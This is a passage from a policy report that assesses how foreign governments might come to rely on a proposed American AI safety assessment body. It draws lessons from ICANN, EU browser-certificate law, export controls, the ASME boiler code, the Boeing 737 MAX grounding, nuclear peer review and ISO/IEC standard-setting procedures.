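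NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) describes this role as clerical. Other governments worried about what the United States might do with it. *Jefferson Rebuffed* (Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz, 2007) gives an example that helps explain why. In August 2005 ICANN was about to decide whether to create .xxx for pornographic sites. It postponed the decision several times after the US government formally protested, and voted against the plan the next May. But ICANN did not always do what American officials wanted. After the invasion of Iraq, the American administrator there asked it to assign .iq to the incoming Iraqi government, and ICANN refused to act for an occupying power.

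### The UN summits

The United Nations held a summit on the information society in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. In Geneva, several developing countries wanted an international body such as the UN to control the internet. Out-Law News reported that delegates could agree only to set up a working group. In July 2005 the group offered four models. One would have given the American oversight role to a new council that included governments. Brazil's delegation complained of a "lack of legitimacy" because one nation decided for everyone.

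The EU had supported the existing arrangements until September 2005, when Britain presented a new European position. Under the European Union's *Proposal for addition to Chair's paper* (2005), governments would agree on principles for matters such as changes to the root zone file. Disputes would go to arbitration based on international law, and governments would stay out of daily operations. The American delegation replied that the United States would keep its "historic role" in authorising changes to the file, according to ITU's *Cracks appear in Fortress Internet* (2005). The American ambassador, David Gross, told The Register (2005) that the EU was moving towards top-down government control.

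Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State and more recently a possible candidate to lead SAFA, wrote to the British foreign secretary to complain. A press report later credited her letter with winning the argument. David Hendon, the EU's lead negotiator, recalls in *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation* that it had no effect on the negotiators. The EU was divided anyway, and most of its delegates preferred to leave the internet to organisations outside government control by the time they reached Tunis.

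Two days before the Tunis summit opened, negotiators still had no agreement. Hendon decided that the only hope was language that no country owned and each could interpret in its own way. He came up with "enhanced cooperation", and both the United States and Brazil indicated that they might accept it.

The final text from the World Summit on the Information Society recognised that the existing arrangements had "worked effectively". It also said that all governments should have an equal role in governing the internet, and that no country should take part in decisions about another country's domain. A new Internet Governance Forum would discuss policy but have no oversight powers. The EU presented the deal as progress towards international control in a statement carried by Scoop, *EU brokers deal on progressive internationalisation of Internet governance*, while American officials assured people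 at home that the forum had no power. The Americans were closer to the truth, since their contract with ICANN continued for another 11 years.

### The 2016 handover

In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role if ICANN could put together a plan with broad international support. The plan had to keep the system secure and stable, satisfy the people who depended on it, and keep the internet open. It also had to preserve what NTIA called the multistakeholder model, in which businesses, engineers, civil society and governments take part. NTIA would not accept a plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation, which ruled out the UN.

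Separate groups wrote handover plans for domain names, numerical internet addresses and the technical codes that computers use to communicate. Another group designed stronger checks on ICANN's board, and the domain-name group made its plan conditional on them. Participants spent more than 26,000 working hours and held more than 600 meetings and calls. The handover cost ICANN $32 million, including $15 million for lawyers, as Murphy (2017) reported in *ICANN's divorce from the US cost $32 million*.

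NTIA approved the plan in June 2016. Some American lawmakers called it a giveaway that could help authoritarian governments, and four states sued to stop it. A federal court in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October.

Under the new arrangement, an ICANN subsidiary manages the root zone, and the domain-name community can replace it if it fails and other remedies have not worked. Five groups share power over ICANN's board. They represent organisations concerned with generic domains, country domains and internet addresses, as well as ordinary users and governments. Any four of the groups can dismiss the whole board or reject its budget, and three can remove a single director.

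Governments otherwise remain advisers, and their officials cannot be voting members of ICANN's board. If no government on ICANN's governmental committee formally objects to a piece of advice, the board needs a 60% vote to reject it and must try in good faith to find a solution both sides can accept. Any single government on the committee can therefore prevent these requirements from applying by formally objecting.

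ICANN is still a California corporation, and the five groups would have to go to a California court to enforce their powers. Verisign still maintains the root zone file, now under a contract with ICANN, according to an NTIA progress report. Foreign governments no longer have to worry that an American official will withhold approval of a change to the root zone, but Congress and American courts can still give ICANN orders.

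Russia and China have long preferred an intergovernmental body to ICANN. UN agreements in 2024 and 2025 repeated the promise of enhanced cooperation but did not create an institution to carry it out, according to BTW Media. Despite some governments' objections, leaders outside ICANN had about as much confidence in it as in the World Bank.

SAFA would begin without a government supervisor, a position ICANN took 18 years to reach. But before the US government gave up its oversight of ICANN, people from outside both the government and the domain-name industry gained a share in the power to dismiss ICANN's board, and SAFA's plan includes no similar arrangement.

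### Browser certificates and the EU's answer

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The website presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that an encryption key belongs to that web address. The browser accepts the certificate only if its issuer is on a list of trusted issuers built into the browser or the operating system.

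An issuer on the list can usually vouch for any website, so one careless issuer can put the users of any site at risk. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created false certificates for Google, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

Certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules in a voluntary group called the CA/Browser Forum. A new rule needs support from two-thirds of voting issuers and a majority of voting browser makers. But Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the most important browser makers, are all American, and each controls its own list of trusted issuers. In 2019 the issuers voted down a proposal to shorten the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. Apple imposed the limit itself the following year, and issuers had to comply for their new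 certificates to work on iPhones.

The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation, on electronic identification, created qualified website authentication certificates, which identify the person or company behind a website. National authorities in the EU supervise the issuers. Browser makers did not give these certificates the special treatment the EU wanted, so in 2021 the European Commission proposed, in Article 45 of the revised regulation, to make them recognise the certificates and display the owner's identity.

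Security researchers first objected publicly in March 2022, in the open letter *Global website security ecosystem at risk* (2022). By January 2023 the European Parliament's industry committee was deadlocked, according to MLex (2023). Browser makers cited security, while certificate issuers argued that users would benefit from knowing who ran a website. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit and colleagues, 2025) records that some supporters dismissed the critics' arguments as disinformation.

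The Internet Society (2023), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, pointed out that a certificate issuer might be good at checking companies' identities but not competent to secure connections. Mozilla worried most that browsers could no longer remove a bad issuer unless its government agreed, Biometric Update reported. More than 400 scientists and researchers from 33 countries warned that governments could use the law to spy on people, according to iTnews Asia's *EU row over certificate authority mandates continues*. A government with influence over an issuer could obtain a false certificate for an email provider, place its own computer between the provider and its users, and read their messages.

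Negotiators reached a deal in November 2023. Last Chance for eIDAS (2023), a campaign against the proposal, understood that they had left Article 45 unchanged and altered only a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. The law the EU adopted in April 2024 requires browsers to recognise the certificates and show the website owner's identity. According to its recitals, browser makers remain free to secure connections with the technology they think best. A browser could therefore use the EU certificate to show who owns a website and a different one for encryption.

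Article 45a lets browsers take precautions against one of these certificates if they have substantiated concerns and notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its status, it will ask the browser maker to end them. The R Street Institute (2024), an American think tank, therefore went too far when it wrote that browsers cannot distrust such a certificate even if they suspect a security problem. Recitals are weaker than articles, so a court may eventually have to decide how much freedom the browsers have.

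The EU could impose this because no large browser maker would give up the European market. But overriding a private foreign body can make people less safe when the body is stricter than the government. An equivalent AI law would make American cloud companies treat a model as safe because a European assessor had passed it, even though the companies might have good reasons to refuse.

### Huawei and the engineers

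In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. Companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list with goods or technology covered by American export rules. This created a problem for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a New York corporation with members around the world. IEEE publishes scientific journals and writes standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi.

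IEEE told journal editors to stop using Huawei employees as peer reviewers, and a screenshot of the email spread on Chinese social media, according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*. The China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* reported. IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, after the US government made clear that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing.

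So the law had never required the ban. But IEEE (2019) explained that the export rules covered its activities in every country, that an email or a conversation could count as an export, and that violators could go to prison. People facing that risk are likely to exclude foreigners whenever they are unsure what the law allows. An AI body's staff could do the same without a government order.

The Commerce Department took five years to fix the problem for standards work, according to its own account in the Federal Register (2024). A temporary licence first allowed American companies to keep developing 5G standards with Huawei. In June 2020 a new rule let them share low-level technology with Huawei in standards organisations. Many still kept quiet, partly because other companies on the Entity List might be present. The department acknowledged that standards organisations had begun to see the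 United States as a "less than ideal place" to meet.

A rule of September 2022 covered other listed companies too, but excluded more than 400 that were listed under certain provisions. In July 2024 the department removed much standards work from its export rules. The exemption covers low-level technology and some cryptography, but only if the standard is already public or the participants intend to publish it.

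SAFA's most important work might not qualify. It could not publish its held-out tests, and information about how a frontier model might help someone build a weapon is unlikely to count as low-level technology. If the information fell under export controls, foreign experts might need American licences to inspect the tests, and the US government could refuse to grant them. It applied export controls to frontier AI in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

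### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions a computer chip can carry out. Anyone may design a chip that uses it, whereas most rival designs require a licence from their owner. The foundation that managed the standard was registered in Delaware, and its foreign members became nervous as the US government tightened controls on Chinese technology companies. In a Reuters interview published in the South China Morning Post, the foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, said members from around the world had told it they would be much more comfortable if it were not American.

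The RISC-V Foundation, now RISC-V International, first mentioned a move in December 2018 and incorporated in Switzerland in March 2020. It says that the United States had not restricted RISC-V and that the move did not get around any existing rules. The purpose of the move was to reassure people deciding whether to invest years of work in the standard.

CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* reports that membership in the RISC-V association grew from 236 in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025. The move to Switzerland may explain little of that growth, because interest in cheap, open chip designs was already rising. The move also did not put RISC-V beyond American influence. In 2023 members of Congress urged the Commerce Department to restrict what American companies could contribute. Such restrictions would have hurt the association because many of its leading engineers work for those companies.

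### What each remedy achieved

| Remedy | Main cost | What it fixed | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory seat at ICANN | Governments' time | The board must take joint advice seriously | The board still decides |
| End of the ICANN contract | $32 million and more than two years' work | US officials no longer approve changes to the root zone | American law and courts |
| Article 45 | Almost three years of lawmaking and a bitter dispute | Browsers must recognise certificates the EU supervises | Disagreement over who may reject an unsafe certificate |
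| RISC-V's relocation | About 15 months from first mention to incorporation | The US government has less direct power over the association | American members must still obey export rules |

SAFA could incorporate abroad most easily before it hired staff and signed contracts. A Swiss SAFA might reassure South Korea a little, but its founders, their models and most of their computers would still be subject to American law. The move also wouldn't reduce the founders' influence over the board. Of these remedies, only ICANN's reform dealt with that kind of problem, by giving outsiders the power to dismiss directors.

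The internet bodies are a poor guide to how SAFA could win initial acceptance, because the world was using their systems before most governments considered objecting. By 2003 a country that rejected ICANN's root zone would have risked cutting its people off from part of the internet. The governments in Tunis could also see that the system worked. Browser certificates spread similarly, because people installed browsers without asking who had chosen the trusted issuers.

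A country can ignore an American safety test without disrupting anyone's computer. Even if developers took the test voluntarily and their customers liked the result, a foreign regulator would still have to decide whether to rely on it, with no record of success to go by. But the regulator would have more bargaining power than the governments in Tunis had, because it could demand a vote, access to the tests or a change in the body's legal home before its country depended on the results.

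## Foreign reliance on American safety certificates and engineering codes

A regulator that accepts an American test result may later learn that it was wrong. Aviation authorities faced this problem in March 2019, after the second crash in five months of a Boeing 737 MAX, a model the US government had certified. Other countries have also adopted American safety practices for boiler-making and nuclear power, where private bodies do some of the work that a government agency does in aviation.

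### The boiler code

In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts responded with strict rules, but other states wrote different ones, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit professional society, published a common code in 1915. By 2011 the code was 16,000 pages long and covered pressure vessels from gas tanks to nuclear reactors.

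Volunteer engineers from manufacturers, buyers, insurers and government inspectorates write the code, and their employers pay for their time. ASME limits the share of a committee that any one of these groups can fill. It sells the code and charges manufacturers for certification, so its income comes from thousands of customers and doesn't depend on any one of them. In 2015 ASME moved its *Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* from yearly changes to a new edition every two years, because users found that easier to absorb. Hassabis's quarterly revisions would be eight times as frequent.

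To put ASME's mark on a pressure vessel, a manufacturer must pass an audit and hire an outside inspection agency, often an insurance company. The agency's inspector checks the work and signs a report on each vessel. Inspectors hold commissions from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, a body run by the chief inspectors of American states and Canadian provinces.

These safeguards failed in 1971. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. One of its vice-presidents was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the rules on these devices. He and the chairman, who worked for an insurer, helped prepare a question to ASME about devices with a time delay, which a small rival, Hydrolevel, sold. The chairman then drafted ASME's answer, which implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell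 & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers. In American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law even though it had not approved the scheme. Whoever answers questions about how to apply SAFA's benchmarks would have a similar opportunity to favour one company without changing the benchmarks themselves.

In 1970 the US Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against ASME and the National Board for shutting out foreign manufacturers, and a settlement two years later opened certification to them. Slides from a National Board meeting record that foreign companies had to meet the same technical requirements as American ones, and that the board had to accept their inspection reports.

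ANSI repeats the common claim that more than 100 countries accept the ASME code. TÜV NORD's *ASME worldwide* lists 113 by name. TÜV NORD is a German inspection company that sells ASME services, so it has an interest in a high number, but readers can compare its list with national laws, which show that acceptance can mean very different things. Canadian provinces make the code compulsory through a Canadian standard, and they review and register each design themselves. China is on the list but also requires a Chinese manufacturing licence. Austria, Belgium and Italy are on it too, but a manufacturer cannot sell an industrial pressure vessel there merely by showing that it follows the ASME code. The figure of 113 is best read as the number of countries where the code has some official use.

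The EU has its own law on pressure equipment, which works like its other product laws. A manufacturer may use the ASME code instead of the standards listed in the European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2025), but proving compliance can then require more paperwork and separate approval for American grades of steel. In either case, an approved inspection body must check the more dangerous kinds of vessel. The European Commission's *PED Guidelines* (2015), which explain how to apply the law, are 263 pages long.

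Europe had a reason for this beyond protecting its manufacturers. Germany, France and Britain each had their own codes, and shared legal requirements let them trade without any country adopting another's. According to a recital in the European Union's first directive on the subject, from 1997, such laws must define "safety and other requirements of society" without reducing justified levels of protection. If the EU had written the ASME code into law and promised to follow each new edition, committees that no European authority appoints could have changed European safety law every two years.

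### How one aviation authority relies on another

The country where an airliner is designed certifies that the design is safe, and other countries usually validate that decision after a shorter review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the first certificate for American aircraft. An agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since May 2011, lets the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrate on the new or critical parts of an American design and rely on the FAA for much of the rest. This avoids duplicate work, but EASA depends on the Americans to point out what is new.

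The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of a 1967 airliner with larger engines. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so a single faulty reading could set it off. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to EASA as either new or critical.

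The FAA had also delegated many of its own checks to Boeing. Under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, employees paid by Boeing approved parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate in this way, because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the aircraft. Hassabis proposed a similar arrangement for the early AI tests, which the frontier labs would help design.

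### Three days in March 2019

A 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the problem but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board.

China banned the 737 MAX on 11 March, before any other country, according to Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis* (2019). Indonesia grounded its fleet the same day. American officials initially saw "no basis" for a ban.

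Singapore followed with a ban on 12 March, effective from 06:00 UTC. By the end of the day Australia, Britain, Germany and several other countries had done the same, and EASA had suspended flights across the EU. Flightradar24's *Airlines and regulators ground 737 MAX in wake of Ethiopian Airlines crash* (2019) recorded the bans as they came in. Australia and Malaysia closed their airspace to the MAX although none of their own airlines flew it. EASA issued one order for European aircraft and another for foreign airlines. EASA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021) later replaced the second order and applied to foreign organisations holding an EASA certificate.

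Canada banned the aircraft on 13 March, after its transport minister saw satellite tracking data that suggested a similarity between the two crashes. At about 19:00 UTC Boeing recommended suspending all 371 MAXs worldwide, while declaring its "full confidence" in their safety. The FAA grounded them within minutes. By then the Canadian airline Sunwing had stopped flying its four MAXs, citing closed airspace at some destinations and saying its reasons were unrelated to safety.

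The regulators disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. The FAA wanted evidence linking the crashes before it grounded the aircraft, while most other authorities wanted evidence that the crashes were unrelated before they let it fly. A country that accepted American AI test results would need to settle the burden of proof in advance, because after an accident the testers and the developer would both have reasons to wait for more evidence.

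### What the inquiries found

The FAA invited experts from NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's and Indonesia's, to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, that its office supervising Boeing may have had too few specialists, and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who made decisions for the FAA. It also found that MCAS had become much more aggressive during development and that Boeing had not updated all the certification documents to match. The review did not condemn delegation itself, but AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called its findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy.

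Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). After 18 months and an estimated 600,000 pages of records, they blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" that resulted from regulatory capture. The US Transportation Department's inspector general was more restrained, concluding in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that it had left the FAA with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

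The last finding is the most worrying for a foreign regulator. EASA could have audited the FAA's procedures in 2017, found that the FAA was following them, and still missed the danger. To find it, EASA's own engineers would have had to examine the software.

### The European and Canadian reviews

After the crashes, EASA reviewed the 737 MAX's whole flight control system, flew the aircraft, and audited both Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer. It also found a separate hazard in the wiring, where damage to a single bundle could have moved the tail surface that MCAS controlled. Boeing had to separate the wires before the MAX could return to service.

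AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) quotes EASA's director, Patrick Ky, as saying that the agency "did not rely on others". EASA disclosed a small exception in a footnote to its report. It had relied partly on other authorities' tests to assess one type of failure, because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator, and it planned to finish that work later.

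The final European order nearly copied the FAA's. Aviation Today's *European Commission Questions EASA Review* (2021) lists two differences: European pilots could switch off a distracting false stall warning, and airlines could not use the autopilot on certain high-precision approaches. EASA had helped work out the modifications, so the American order already reflected some of its demands, and the similarity does not necessarily mean that the second review added little. Canada also did its own review and let pilots silence the warning.

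This independence took around 20 experts around 20 months, according to EASA (2020), or about 33 person-years if they worked on it full-time. An agency would need about 400 experts to fit the same effort into the 30 days that Hassabis proposed for reviewing a frontier model. A routine check would take much less work, but few countries could staff a review of this kind even once.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and EASA followed in January 2021. China, the first country to ban the aircraft, was among the last to let its airlines resume flights, in January 2023. Its poor trade relations with the United States may have contributed to the delay.

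### How far trust had returned by 2026

Ky told the European Parliament in 2021 that EASA had been steadily reducing its involvement in American projects and would now increase it. Five years later EASA and the FAA were working more closely again, though EASA still validated the largest version of the 737 MAX, the MAX 10, itself. In June 2026 the FAA's deputy administrator expected EASA to approve the MAX 10 at the same time as the FAA or very soon after, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La certification des 737 MAX 7 et 10 par la FAA* (2026).

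The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, more than nine years after Boeing introduced it. According to *FAA vor Zulassung der Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026), a late software problem affecting abandoned landings briefly put the approval in doubt, but the FAA decided it was not a safety concern. The aircraft still has 1,555 orders from more than 30 customers, including Ryanair, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

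One of EASA's demands has since spread beyond Europe. In 2021 the agency agreed with Boeing on a more reliable way to handle faulty sensor readings, which Boeing would build into the MAX 10 and add to older MAXs. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, the MAX 10 has an enhanced system of this kind, and existing MAXs must have similar protection by October 2029. The article also describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified under all the requirements of a law Congress passed in 2020 in response to the crashes.

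The FAA has also returned some authority to Boeing. In 2019 the agency took over the final safety approval of each new MAX. The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reported that Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's have alternated weeks since September 2025.

Political pressure may now be a bigger threat to mutual trust than weak oversight. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to impose a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft and cancel their American certificates unless Canada approved four business jets from the American company Gulfstream. Telegraph India's *Trump threatens 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft* noted that the FAA appears to have no legal power to cancel certificates for economic reasons. Canada approved all four within a month, including two that had only conditional approval in the United States. The FAA had given Gulfstream until the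 end of 2026 to prove that those two jets' fuel systems would work in icy conditions, according to Narcity's *Canada just approved US-made jets under threat of massive new tariffs*.

Trump later claimed that Canada had held up the jets for ten years to protect its own manufacturer, a claim that BNN Bloomberg's *Fact check* (2026) judged misleading. Canadian regulators may have been about to approve the jets anyway, so the timing does not prove that they gave in to the threat. But other countries now have less reason to treat Canada's approval of an American aircraft as independent evidence that it is safe. A government that approved an American AI model under a similar threat would lose credibility in the same way.

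### Peer review in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down after a valve stuck open. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the Pennsylvania operators. By the end of 1979 American power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to pass on such lessons. Every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to it and pays dues.

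An INPO team visits each plant about every two years, for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes staff from other companies' plants, watches people at work and looks for weaknesses, even where the plant meets every legal requirement. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, which embarrasses those with poor results.

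The public does not see the grades. INPO argues that staff admit mistakes more freely when those mistakes won't be made public. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can read the reviews, and INPO also sends it reports on safety incidents. A campaign group asked the NRC for some of those reports, but a federal appeals court ruled in Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC (1992) that the agency could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

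Poor grades also cost operators money. American nuclear operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Because the members share the cost of a serious accident at any of their plants, each has a financial reason to want the others inspected strictly. The published accounts of SAFA don't describe a similar financial stake for its founders in one another's safety.

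INPO needed the NRC's help with its most stubborn member, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years before the NRC shut it in 1987, after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and its two top executives left. Unplanned shutdowns at American plants fell sharply over the following decades, but the NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

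The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, persuaded operators elsewhere that they needed something like INPO. In 1989 they met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) instead of simply putting themselves under the American institute. WANO had a head office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Soviet operators could therefore accept a method resembling INPO's from an organisation they helped to govern. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's nuclear company changed its reviewers by moving from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris one.

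WANO's reviews are also confidential. Before 2011 they concentrated on how people operated reactors and paid little attention to whether a plant's design could survive a large tsunami. That year a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, which was run by Tepco, a WANO member. WANO's members then agreed to widen the reviews and hold them every four years instead of every six.

Governments never treated these reviews as a substitute for public authority. Neither INPO nor WANO can close a reactor, both answer to the companies they review, and people living near a plant cannot read the results. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to have a regulator with legal powers and to keep it separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members are governments, also sends safety reviewers when a country invites them, and normally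 releases their reports after 90 days unless that country objects. Governments rely on separate inspectors from the agency, rather than an association of power companies, to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

### Text, certificate or advice

| | ASME code | FAA certificate | INPO and WANO reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others accept | A written text | A finding that a design is safe | Advice from other operators |
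| Who pays | Buyers of the code and certified manufacturers | Mainly US taxpayers and air travellers, while Boeing pays its delegated staff | Nuclear operators |
| Who decides in each country | The safety regulator | The aviation authority | The nuclear regulator |
| Who can check | Anyone who buys the code | Authorities with enough engineers and access to the manufacturer's data | The operator and the reviewers, plus the NRC in the United States |
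| How reliance ends | A regulator keeps an old edition or adds conditions | An authority bans flights, within hours if necessary | An operator ignores the advice or leaves |

Under SAFA's reported plans, its written standards would resemble the ASME code, a passing test result would resemble an FAA certificate, and its work on incident reports would resemble INPO's.

Funding does not explain which of these arrangements failed. The FAA is a public agency, yet it missed the danger in MCAS, while EASA, which did the most thorough foreign review, charges manufacturers for certification at rates fixed in EU law. Boeing's influence came mainly from its control of information and from the FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing staff. Public funding for SAFA would not fix either problem if developers still supplied most of the expertise.

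Foreign governments would also find it harder to withdraw acceptance from an AI model than from an aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX was visible on radar, countries could close their airspace to it, and airlines could use other aircraft. A government might order a developer to block access to an online model, but hospitals or banks that relied on it could be left without a replacement. If the developer had released the model for download, the government could not recall the copies. A country that accepts American test results therefore needs to do more of its checking before release than aviation authorities did with the MAX.

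## The international bodies already writing AI standards

Few countries could do that much checking alone, so some might prefer a standard that many countries had examined and voted on. Several organisations already write AI standards this way. The most active is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. SAFA could take part in its work, supply it with drafts, or compete with it for users.

According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017, and ANSI, the American member of ISO, runs its secretariat. ANSI does a lot of administrative work in this role, but it has only one vote, like every other participating country, and as secretariat it must set aside its national position. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating countries, which must vote, and 25 observers.

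The alternatives to SC 42 have problems of their own. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, critics accuse the International Telecommunication Union of weak procedures and politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have stopped taking part. IEEE also writes AI standards, but a disproportionate number of its participants are American.

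### From proposal to publication

The current rules in the ISO/IEC directives (2026) took effect on 5 October 2026. A proposal for a new standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of those supporters must also promise to provide experts to work on it.

A working group writes a draft, and the committee's members normally have at least eight weeks to comment. The chair decides when they have reached consensus. Consensus requires a real effort to reconcile opposing views, but it doesn't require unanimity, and no one has a veto.

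The draft then goes to all national members of ISO and IEC, including those outside SC 42, for a 12-week vote. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise a revised text usually goes to a final six-week vote. ISO and IEC cancel any project that has not reached this last stage within 36 months, though they may allow one extension of up to a year.

To pass either vote, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Abstentions don't count.

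Suppose SC 42's 45 participating members consider an American test for deception, and 28 vote for it, 12 vote against and five abstain. The draft has 70% of the 40 votes cast, which meets the first condition. Suppose 20 countries outside the committee also vote, 14 for and six against. Then 18 of the 60 votes, or 30%, are against the draft, so it fails.

However, ISO and IEC do not count a vote against a draft if the country gives no technical comments with it. If four of the 12 participating members that voted no had given no such comments, 14 of the 56 counted votes would be against. That is exactly a quarter, so the draft would pass. A country that objected to SAFA only because three AI companies paid for it would therefore also have to find a technical fault for its vote to count.

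The rule on opposing votes gives Europe considerable power. If all 27 EU countries voted against a draft and submitted valid comments, it would fail unless at least 108 countries voted. The United States could not block a draft alone. According to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, poorer countries often abstain, so they have less influence than they could have given how many of them there are. One interviewee thought a newcomer needed more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

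### Shortcuts for outside texts

Until October 2026, ISO and IEC had two main shortcuts for texts another organisation had already written. The fast-track procedure sent an existing standard straight to a vote of all national members. A second route let approved outside groups, such as consortia, submit their specifications to the joint committee on information technology, the parent committee of SC 42. ISO (2026) announced that a single adoption process would replace both.

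Any participating member of SC 42 can now propose an outside text if the organisation that published it agrees. ANSI could therefore propose a SAFA standard even if SAFA admitted no foreign members. SAFA could also apply to become a "Recognized Submitter", which would let it propose texts itself for an initial two years.

| Route | Ballots and comment periods | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary development | Proposal (12 weeks), committee comments (8), vote of all members (12), final vote (6) | 38 weeks, plus time for drafting and revision |
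| Adoption proposed by a participating member | Committee ballot (4 weeks), vote of all members (12) | 16 weeks |
| Adoption proposed by a Recognized Submitter | Recognition (8 weeks, first time only), committee ballot (4), vote of all members (12) | 24 weeks, then 16 for later texts |

The committee can shorten the proposal ballot to eight weeks and sometimes skip the comments or the final vote. Even so, Roberts and Ziosi say an ISO standard usually takes 18 to 36 months, so adoption could save a year or more.

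SAFA might also want to become a liaison organisation, which can comment on drafts and, in the highest category, propose new work. To qualify for that category, it would have to be non-profit, be open to members worldwide or across a broad region, and have a process for reaching consensus. Two-thirds of SC 42's voting participants would also have to agree. In mid-2026 the committee had 26 liaisons in this category. They included Consumers International and MLCommons, a consortium that writes AI benchmarks, but not the Frontier Model Forum.

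### China's wireless standard

China used the fast track in 2005 to propose WAPI, a wireless network security method that a company in Xi'an had developed. China had earlier planned to require WAPI at home, which would have made foreign manufacturers work with one of 11 Chinese companies. It postponed the plan after the US State Department objected, according to Ellinger (2006).

WAPI's rival was 802.11i, a security standard from IEEE. ISO and IEC put both to a vote at the same time. IT World Canada reported that when voting closed on 7 March 2006, WAPI had 8 votes for and 17 against, while 802.11i had 24 for and 3 against.

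An IEEE working group had complained that WAPI used an undisclosed algorithm and that its supporters would not give working devices to companies outside China. IEEE had an interest in objecting because it was promoting the rival standard. But InformationWeek reported that some of the voting countries also objected that WAPI's development had been relatively closed.

China blamed the result on lobbying by IEEE, which it said Intel dominated. *ISO Says “No” to WAPI, China is Not Amused* quotes a press report that some members had noted intense lobbying during the five-month ballot. New Zealand voted for 802.11i but thought parts of WAPI might be valuable later. A meeting in June confirmed the result, and China's appeals did not change it.

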